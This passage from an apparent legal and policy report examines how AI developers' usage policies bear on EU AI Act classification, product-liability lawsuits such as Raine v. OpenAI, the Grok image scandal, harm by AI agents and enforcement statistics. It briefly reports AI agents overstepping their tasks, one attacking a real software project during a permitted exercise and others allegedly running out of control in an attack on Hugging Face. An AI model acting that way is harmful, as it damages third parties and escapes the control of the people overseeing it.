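An earlier version of the Act would have given exclusions much more legal weight. In December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position on the Commission's 2021 proposal that would have applied an adapted form of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes. A provider could have avoided these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the system's instructions or accompanying information.

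The Council attached conditions to this exemption. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion was not justified if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that detected or was told of misuse also had to take proportionate measures to prevent more of it.

The clause needed these conditions because any developer could easily add an exclusion to its terms. If that had been enough, the requirements would have applied to almost nobody. The good-faith condition ruled out exclusions that the developer didn't mean. The misuse condition addressed cases where the developer was sincere but its customers were likely to ignore the exclusion.

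But the second condition might have removed the exemption altogether for a general chatbot like ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about a week before the Council agreed its position. The developer of a product with millions of users always has some reason to expect misuse, so authorities would have had to decide how much expected misuse was enough to remove the exemption.

The final Act dropped the clause. It gave developers of general-purpose models their own duties, including the documentation described in the annexes, and left high-risk uses to Article 25 and the rules on intended purpose. Under Article 25(2), a developer can still state that its system is not for high-risk use. The statement does not have to be made in good faith, but it only releases the developer from having to help the new provider.

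### The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which expressly include the usage policy and the terms of service among the documents that show a system's purpose.

In one of the two situations the draft covers, a developer presents its system as broadly useful across many contexts and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would then treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

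In the other case, the terms exclude high-risk uses, but the developer's overall presentation, examples or product positioning provides for or promotes them. The exclusion is then "insufficient". A developer that wants to limit its product must describe the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

Under the draft, a usage policy can therefore help to define the intended purpose, but only if the developer's other published material is consistent with it. A clause deep in the terms that excludes ranking job candidates won't help much if the home page shows a recruiter doing exactly that. The FDA takes a similar view of disclaimers.

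The first situation could have larger consequences. Developers usually advertise their chatbots for almost any office work, and some of their policies permit high-stakes uses under certain conditions. On a plain reading of the draft, the general version of such a chatbot would be a high-risk system, even if its developer had never thought about hiring. The MHRA treats medical software similarly when its maker doesn't specify which patients it is for.

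A good objection to this approach is that the Commission relies partly on foreseeability to decide what the intended purpose includes, even though its draft explains that foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside that purpose. A developer could argue that the Commission is attributing to it a purpose it never specified, whereas Article 3(12) refers to what the provider has specified. The best answer is that a company selling a tool for every task has specified a very broad purpose, and foreseeability only helps to identify the tasks. That answer works well for a chatbot marketed as an assistant for "all your work", but less well for one whose developer says very little about what it is for.

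The draft may also encourage developers to add a blanket exclusion of high-risk uses to their European terms and remove the matching examples from their websites. These changes would make their documents more consistent but wouldn't provide more evidence about how the models perform.

The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes.

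### An employer that screens job applicants with a chatbot

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft's policy forbids using Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a customer company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the Act's rules on changed purposes a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

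Suppose a developer sells a general chatbot whose terms ban screening job applicants. In 2028, after the rules have started to apply, an employer with 200 applications for one job asks the chatbot to pick the best 20. The Act lists sorting CVs for recruitment as a high-risk use. It exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but Osborne Clarke warns that the draft guidelines may make this exemption narrower than many providers expect. The exemption is unlikely to cover a system used to reject 180 applicants.

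Who counts as the provider depends on what else the developer has published. The table applies the draft guidelines to three versions of the case.

| The developer's terms and marketing | Does the intended purpose include hiring? | Likely provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| The terms ban screening, and the marketing and examples are consistent with the ban | No | The employer, if its use counts as changing the purpose |
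| The terms ban screening, but the website offers a template for ranking CVs | Yes | The developer |
| The terms don't mention screening, and the developer sells the chatbot for all office work | Yes | The developer |

In the first version, the ban helps the developer a great deal, because the employer may have to carry out a provider's duties for a system it didn't build and can't inspect. The developer also doesn't have to share what it knows about the chatbot's failures if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A ban on one use, such as screening applicants, may be too narrow to qualify for this exemption, which refers to high-risk systems in general.

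Most employers couldn't meet these duties, so they would have to stop using the chatbot to rank applicants or buy a product made for hiring. That is reasonable, because nobody has shown that the chatbot ranks applicants fairly. But this outcome depends on employers knowing the rule. If this employer doesn't know it, a system that nobody assessed for hiring has sorted the CVs of the 180 rejected applicants.

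It is also uncertain whether the employer has "modified" the purpose. Since the Act defines the purpose as what the provider intends, the employer could argue that it misused the product without changing its purpose. CEE Legal Matters argues instead that screening CVs would fundamentally change the system's purpose for that company. This reading seems closer to the aim of Article 25, which would do little about general-purpose systems if a deployer could avoid it by making no technical changes. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should help settle the question.

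It is less clear that the employer is a deployer if one recruiter used the chatbot secretly, against the employer's rules. The Act defines a deployer as an organisation that uses a system "under its authority", so the employer could fairly argue that it never authorised this use. That argument would be much weaker if managers knew about the shortlists and relied on them.

In the second version, the developer can't rely on its terms because it supplied a template for the prohibited use. It would have to either meet the high-risk requirements for hiring or remove the template and make its materials consistent. The result is the same in the third version because the terms don't address hiring, and the developer might gain the most there from adding a ban.

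Different authorities could examine the developer and the employer. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise deployers outside the developer's corporate group. The AI Office might accept that the chatbot isn't meant for hiring while a national authority decides that the employer never changed its purpose. Unless the two authorities coordinated, neither company would then count as the provider of a high-risk system.

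### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers cannot rely on their stated purpose alone to avoid this ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

The ban covers systems that developers intend to generate such material, and systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it without significant technical modification if the developer hasn't put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The developer must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The Council's 2022 clause also addressed knowledge of misuse, but this ban applies whether or not the developer has excluded the use.

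The European Union lists "usage restrictions" as a possible safeguard, alongside measures such as training a model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A usage policy clause can therefore contribute to compliance, but the developer would need evidence that its safeguards work in practice.

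Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to generate this material. Suppose an image generator's policy forbids undressing people in photographs, but the generator does it whenever someone rephrases the request. A business that deliberately uses the generator this way breaks the law. The developer can break it too by selling the generator without adequate safeguards, even though its policy forbids the use.

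## Whether breaking the policy moves responsibility to the user

In November 2025, OpenAI told a California court that a teenager's "unintended use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and cited rules it said he had broken. OpenAI was using its policy much as a device maker uses an intended-use statement, to limit which uses it takes responsibility for.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to their complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and gradually came to confide in it. They allege that it was discussing methods of suicide with him by January 2025 and helping him plan his death by April. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged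 more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. It denied that ChatGPT caused the death, and argued that if anything could count as a cause, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It relied on several of its terms:

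- Adam needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*.
- The usage policies prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, as the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* records.
- Users could not bypass ChatGPT's safety measures, which OpenAI says Adam did.
- Users agreed not to rely on its output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", a clause quoted by Booth (2025), in *USA*, a Guardian report on the filing.

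These terms partly serve as an intended-use statement, since the age rule covers who the product is for and the self-harm rule excludes a purpose. But a device maker that limits its product to certain patients must also consider the effects of predictable use by others. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam died. Until then, the rule about parental permission depended largely on teenagers obeying it.

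OpenAI's other main argument, that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death, doesn't depend on its policy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats. If a jury accepts OpenAI's argument about the cause, the company could win without proving misuse.

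The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He meant that a long, intimate conversation was a normal use of ChatGPT, whatever the terms said about its subject.

### Where the cases stand

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (3 February 2026) brought Raine and 11 other cases together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Coordination puts lawsuits from different California courts before one judge. OpenAI supported it and the Raine family opposed it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, five of the eight cases in the original petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

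In their petition, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was defective because it remembered intimate facts about its users, imitated human empathy, agreed with people too readily and prolonged conversations. They say these features fostered dependency, and that OpenAI neither tested the product adequately nor warned people about the risks. They expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, so a ruling on misuse in one could affect many others.

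By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was careful, would not apply. The plaintiffs would still have their negligence claims, which require showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

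A related federal case has also survived an early challenge. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were plotting against him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and a separate state case concerns his mother's death. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case in favour of the state proceedings, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

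In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of the claims she brought against the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, the judge held that the company's app could be a product and that the company owed a duty of care. The judge was deciding whether the claims could go forward, not whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

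No court appears to have decided whether breaking an AI developer's usage policy supports a misuse defence, so for now the answer has to come from general product law.

### How the misuse defence works

California's courts would probably take the question in this order.

1. **Was it misuse at all?** In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product isn't as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". Someone who stands on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb isn't using it as intended, but the maker should expect people to do this. A user can therefore break a maker's rule without committing misuse in the legal sense.

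2. **Could the maker have foreseen it?** Under the state's standard jury instruction, the defendant has to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Few uses of a mass-market product are that unusual.

3. **Was the user partly to blame?** Even if the misuse was foreseeable, the jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. The California Supreme Court extended this rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a case about a driver thrown from his car.

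4. **Could a safer design have prevented the harm?** If so, a warning may not be enough. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, generally requires a manufacturer to adopt a reasonable safer design when a warning would leave a significant risk.

OpenAI's defence in Raine looks weak on foreseeability. Teenagers use ChatGPT for homework, some of them are unhappy, and a conversation about schoolwork can become one about suicide without any extraordinary event. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old whose father brought one of the latest cases, also started with schoolwork.

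OpenAI might do better arguing comparative fault, as manufacturers have in other cases, including the Tesla Autopilot litigation. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and put 30% of the fault on the user, the family would receive $7 million. But California judges a child's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience. A jury may also be reluctant to blame a suicidal teenager for a vulnerability that the family says ChatGPT should have been designed to handle.

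The calculation changes when the user harms someone else, as in the case over Suzanne Adams's death. She did not misuse ChatGPT, so her own fault would not reduce the award. Under California law, however, a defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as the loss of a parent's companionship, but can be liable for all the economic damages. Suppose a jury awarded $2 million in economic damages and $8 million in non-economic damages, and put 40% of the fault on OpenAI and 60% on Soelberg. OpenAI would owe:

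$2 million + 40% × $8 million = $5.2 million

A user's wrongdoing can reduce what the developer pays even when the victim did nothing wrong. But the reduction is based on what the user did, so it would be available even if OpenAI had no usage policy.

#### Warnings and safer designs

A usage policy isn't a very good warning, because few people read it and it doesn't appear when the danger arises. ChatGPT reportedly told Adam to seek help at least 100 times, and those messages are much better evidence for OpenAI because they reached the person at risk at roughly the right moment.

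OpenAI could also cite the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which lets a seller assume that people will read and follow an adequate warning. The later Restatement rejects that approach because people predictably miss or ignore warnings. For example, a saw maker that can cheaply fit a guard shouldn't leave it off and rely on a warning label.

For a chatbot, the equivalent of the guard might be a model that reliably refuses to discuss methods of self-harm, or a system that alerts a parent. In May 2026 OpenAI began introducing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. This suggests that such designs are feasible now, but the plaintiffs would have to show that one was feasible in early 2025 and would have helped.

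These designs have drawbacks too. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide might leave someone with nobody to talk to, and a system that often raised false alarms could discourage people from being honest. A jury can consider these drawbacks, but it is then comparing designs, and the policy's ban on self-harm has little bearing on which design was better.

### Whether banning a use shows that the developer foresaw it

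In its answer, OpenAI called Adam's use unforeseeable and also cited a rule against that use. A company can't easily do both, because if it wrote a rule about self-harm, someone there must have thought that people might use ChatGPT in connection with it.

One reply is that we shouldn't penalise a manufacturer for warning people. If every listed danger became an admission, lawyers would advise companies to list fewer dangers, and users would know less. Some legal rules already reflect this concern. As noted in the discussion of health chatbots, the FDA doesn't treat a drug company's warning about an unapproved use as evidence that it intends the use. California's Evidence Code also prevents plaintiffs from using precautions a company took after an accident to prove negligence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to strict product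 liability, partly because it thought a mass producer would improve a dangerous product even if the change could be used as evidence against it.

The reply rebuts the claim that the clause is an admission of fault, because a ban on self-harm doesn't show that ChatGPT was defective or that OpenAI was careless. It is less effective against using the clause as evidence of what OpenAI knew, and that knowledge is the issue when OpenAI says the use was unforeseeable.

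A company would also gain little by deleting the clause, because the test is what a reasonable maker would have expected. In Raine, the alleged flags on more than 200 of Adam's messages would be stronger evidence of foresight than any policy. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI published this figure after Adam's death, but it is hard to believe that the company could not have imagined the problem six months earlier.

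A general ban on violent use is weaker evidence that a developer could have foreseen a particular crime. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for violence shows that it expected some users to be violent, but not that it could have identified this one. The gunman's messages, and how OpenAI's systems handled them, would be better evidence of that. Rinkerman lists the duty to identify likely misuse and badly motivated users among the main unsettled questions in these cases.

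### What a contract can shift

Apart from foreseeability, a developer could argue that users agreed to bear the risk. That argument is difficult to make against an injured consumer. The California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a seller's contractual limits on its warranty didn't affect its strict liability for a defective car. California law also lets minors disaffirm, or cancel, most contracts, so OpenAI could have trouble holding a 16-year-old to its terms. People a user injures may have no contract with the developer.

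In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley question whether developers could enforce their usage restrictions in court even against the people who accepted them. Many of these restrictions are licences, which require the developer to hold a right it can license, and they argue that copyright mostly doesn't protect model weights or outputs. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law may override that claim if the contract in effect creates a private copyright where Congress provided none. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of these terms.

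Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are even less likely to be enforceable than rules on responsible use. They also see advantages in this, because broad terms can deter honest research and restrict competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

Their argument doesn't defeat a misuse defence, because a developer that can't sue a user for breaking a clause can still show the clause to a jury as evidence of what it told the user. But the argument weakens any claim that the policy has settled who is responsible. If a court wouldn't award the developer any damages for the breach, the breach is a poor reason to deny compensation to the user's family.

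Contracts between businesses shift costs more effectively. If a start-up builds a symptom checker on OpenAI's models, breaks the rule on licensed advice and injures a patient, its contract with OpenAI doesn't limit the patient's right to sue both companies. But if the patient wins against OpenAI, the indemnity in OpenAI's business agreement may let OpenAI recover the money from the start-up. The policy then helps determine which company pays in the end, although OpenAI benefits only if the start-up has money or insurance.

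### The state lawsuits over safety claims

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

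In the eight October lawsuits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite risks to children, bad medical and tax advice, and encouragement of delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of falsely presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable".

Misuse is a less natural defence here, because the states are complaining about what OpenAI said, and no user's conduct changes that. OpenAI could still cite its terms as part of what it said. A person who has agreed not to treat ChatGPT as a sole source of truth has had some notice that it makes mistakes. The states could answer that parents saw the advertising and the app store age rating, not that clause. They argue that the 12+ and 13+ ratings were part of a façade of safety.

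A usage policy could even help the states. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers, while its lawyers cited terms under which a teenager's reliance on it was improper, a judge may ask which description the company believed. The European Commission demands the same consistency in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled several of these questions by statute. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it through the cloud, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would be much less useful in the EU.

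Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which, according to the recitals, includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the way children can be expected to behave. This would probably cover a lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot, but it might not cover an adult who spends weeks defeating its safeguards to get instructions for a poison.

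The recitals also state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. A usage policy's list of prohibited uses is quite similar to such a list of side effects. The directive also prevents a company from excluding or limiting its liability to an injured person by contract.

A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But if a third party contributed to the harm, the manufacturer owes the victim the full amount. In a case like that of Suzanne Adams, where the user was the third party, the developer of a defective chatbot would have to compensate the victim's family for all the damage covered and could then try to recover a share from the user.

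| Question | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is a cloud-based chatbot a product? | Undecided for ChatGPT | Yes, as software |
| Does a foreseeable misuse defeat the claim? | Usually not | Usually not |
| Can the injured user's own fault reduce the award? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a third party's fault reduce what the developer owes the victim? | Yes, for non-economic damages | No |
| Can consumer terms exclude the liability? | Generally not, for strict liability | No |

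The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so it wouldn't help an applicant who missed out on a job because a chatbot ranked CVs badly. It also exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially, which may exclude some open-weight models.

Developers may also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which is not a product under the recitals. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs because software produces the advice for each user, and a flaw in the software can cause the same error repeatedly.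 That seems a good reason to treat the chatbot as a product, but the court hasn't yet decided the point.

ChatGPT was released in 2022, before the directive applies. Under the recitals, however, a product counts as newly placed on the market when a software update substantially changes it. A major new model could therefore bring a chatbot within the new rules.

### Grok and deliberate misuse

The family in Raine has a sympathetic case because Adam, the user, was the person who died. The argument for blaming the user is much stronger when the user sets out to hurt someone else.

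In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI's policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

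X first responded by threatening users who prompted Grok to make illegal content with the same consequences as those who uploaded it. This was fair as a statement about the users. A person who asks for a sexual image of a child has done something very wrong, and a clear rule and a suspended account are appropriate.

Blaming users for breaking the policy was not an adequate answer about Grok. The misuse was easy to foresee, since xAI had banned it and "nudify" apps had existed for years. The victims had no part in it. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Because X introduced this block in two weeks, it will find it hard to argue that a safer design wasn't available.

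Regulators mostly focused on the companies, which they could investigate without deciding that the users were innocent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later and then sent a letter demanding that it stop. On 26 January the European Commission began proceedings to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before introducing Grok's features.

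xAI also tried to use its terms against a person who said she was a victim. When a woman sued in New York over sexualised images of herself, xAI brought its own claim against her, arguing that its terms required her to sue in Texas. Such a clause can affect where a dispute takes place, but it has no bearing on whether Grok was reasonably safe.

The EU's new ban on systems that generate such images puts the duty on the developer as well as the user. That seems right for Grok, because one change to the model can prevent thousands of images, while punishing users afterwards does little for a woman whose picture has already spread.

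### Harm by AI agents

When an agent causes harm, there may be no misuse by the user for the developer to cite. In the UK AISI test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while working on a permitted security exercise. Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for what their agents do, but an agent can harm a third party even when the user gave it a lawful task and followed every rule.

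A clause that makes the user responsible assigns them a risk they may not be able to control. It has some justification, because the user chooses the task, decides which accounts and tools the agent can reach, and may be the only person able to stop it. A company that gives an agent the password to its payment system and leaves it unsupervised for a weekend deserves some of the blame for any harm that results. But the developer trained the model and knows far more about how it fails, and third parties harmed by the agent never agreed to the clause.

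Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. This applies to both the developer of an agent and the business that deployed it.

The section doesn't settle whether the developer or the user is responsible. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If a travel agency asks an AI agent to find cheaper hotel rates and the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system, the developer can argue that the agency gave the agent too much access and ignored its alerts. The agency can reply that no reasonable customer would expect a request for a price comparison to end in a break-in. A jury could hold both liable. The clause that makes users answerable might be relevant to what the agency knew,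 or to an indemnity between the two companies, but it wouldn't bind the hotel.

A lawsuit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, may test how far a developer is responsible for its agents' actions. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. Section 1714.46 would prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense, though OpenAI could still contest what it knew and whether it took reasonable care.

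The October state lawsuits cite the same incident, and Iowa's includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If something goes wrong while a developer's own staff are running the agents, there is no customer whose breach of the policy could explain the harm.

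## Enforcement: how far the written limits hold in practice

A usage policy would describe a boundary like a vehicle's operational design domain if the product reliably blocked prohibited uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have built systems that stop some prohibited uses, but they miss others and sometimes block permitted ones.

### From refusal to suspension

Developers first train the model itself to refuse many prohibited requests, and separate software may also block an answer. They then monitor use. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists monitoring methods that include classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Users and outsiders can also report violations. Staff may review what these methods flag, and OpenAI considers the severity of a violation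 and the user's record before it warns the user or restricts or closes the account.

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, Anthropic warns a business that builds on Claude when violations across its whole account pass certain thresholds, so a few prompts that break the rules may not trigger a warning for a large app. Anthropic can also pause an entire organisation's access because of unusual activity, including access for members whose own accounts are in good standing.

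A developer shouldn't suspend everyone its software flags, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million conversations break the policy, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It then flags 900 prohibited conversations and 4,995 permitted ones, so only about 15% of the flags are correct. Human review or waiting for repeated flags can remove many of the mistakes, but reviewers cost money and waiting gives a real offender more time.

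Anthropic has an appeal form for banned users, and OpenAI takes appeals by email. OpenAI says it "may" tell users the details and reasons for a decision, but doesn't promise to.

User reports seem to be a weak part of enforcement, judging by one small test from September 2025. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old in Ireland sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Within two weeks they had received one reply, which didn't identify the report it was about. OpenAI may have reviewed the other 19 without replying, but the researchers had no way to know.

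### Blocked requests and verified users

Anthropic tells users that a blocked output "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy, so in some areas the limits built into Claude are stricter than the written ones. The policy lets a hospital's security team look for weaknesses in the hospital's own network, but the team's request can look exactly like one from a criminal trying to break in. If the software can't distinguish the two requests, Anthropic has to block both or allow both.

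In other areas the written limits are stricter than their enforcement, because the breach happens where Anthropic can't see it and the conversation itself may look normal. A student can ask Claude for an essay on the French Revolution and hand it in as their own work, which the policy prohibits without permission or attribution. An employer can ask Claude to rank job candidates and then skip the human review that Anthropic requires.

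Developers could narrow this second gap by monitoring users more closely or by making models refuse more requests. But Klyman warns that close monitoring could violate users' privacy, and that stricter enforcement could make models refuse more harmless requests.

Verification programmes address the first gap. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and accepted applicants get Claude with adjusted safeguards. The policy already permits the hospital security team's work, but Claude won't do it unless the team is accepted into the programme. OpenAI's case-by-case approvals, by contrast, allow a partner to do something the policy otherwise prohibits.

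These programmes bring the product a little closer to an intended-use statement, because their conditions of use include who the user is. Checking that an applicant is a real biologist shows that the applicant is less likely to misuse Claude, but it provides no evidence that Claude's answers about biology are right.

A developer also has to know who its users are. Since November 2026, other companies have needed OpenAI's approval to run a service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model for their features are exempt. OpenAI doesn't explain the rule, but one likely reason is that an intermediary makes it harder to identify who sent a request. The rule partly restores the advance approval that OpenAI dropped for deployers' applications in 2022.

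### What the numbers of bans and reports show

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The table draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) for late 2024, and on its replacement, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), with the January 2026 and July 2026 updates. The appeal figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's, as quoted by No AI Lockout, a site that campaigns against account lockouts.

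| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, possibly because misuse increased, Anthropic got better at finding it, or Claude had more users. Many of the bans may have little to do with harmful use. Anthropic also bans people for creating accounts from unsupported countries and for breaching its terms of service, and it doesn't separate these bans in the total. Its August 2025 page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while the two 2026 updates also mention the terms and the rules on regions. One person who keeps opening new accounts can be counted many times.

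Overturned bans are some evidence of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned the ban in about 11% of appeals, up from 3% in the previous six months. The true share may be slightly different, because Anthropic may have decided some appeals in a later period than it received them. Overturned bans were about 0.4% of all bans, but we can't treat that as the error rate, because some people who were wrongly banned won't have appealed. We also can't apply the 11% to all bans, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

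The more serious gap is that nobody counts undetected violations. Suppose 100,000 people break a policy and the developer catches 10% of them. It bans 10,000 people, and 90,000 offenders keep their access. If 20,000 people break the policy and the developer catches half, it also bans 10,000, but only 10,000 offenders keep their access. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to estimate its detection rate, for example by having people carefully review a random sample of conversations.

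#### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US developers send reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, about 84% from hash-matching. A classifier for previously unknown material produced another 2,018. The split partly reflects that known images are easier to recognise than new ones, so it is a poor guide to how common each kind of material is.

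OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. TechStory reports 75,027 for the first half of 2025 and 947 for the first half of 2024. The companies have different products and numbers of users, and OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content. These figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT has eight times as much of this material as Claude, or that abuse rose more than a hundredfold in two years.

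OpenAI's transparency page doesn't give a total for banned accounts. OpenAI publishes enforcement figures for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* cautions against comparing them directly with other services or periods. If OpenAI removes content and also closes the account, it counts two actions. It also categorizes warnings as suspensions of service, so a reader could easily overestimate how many people lost access.

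#### Threat reports

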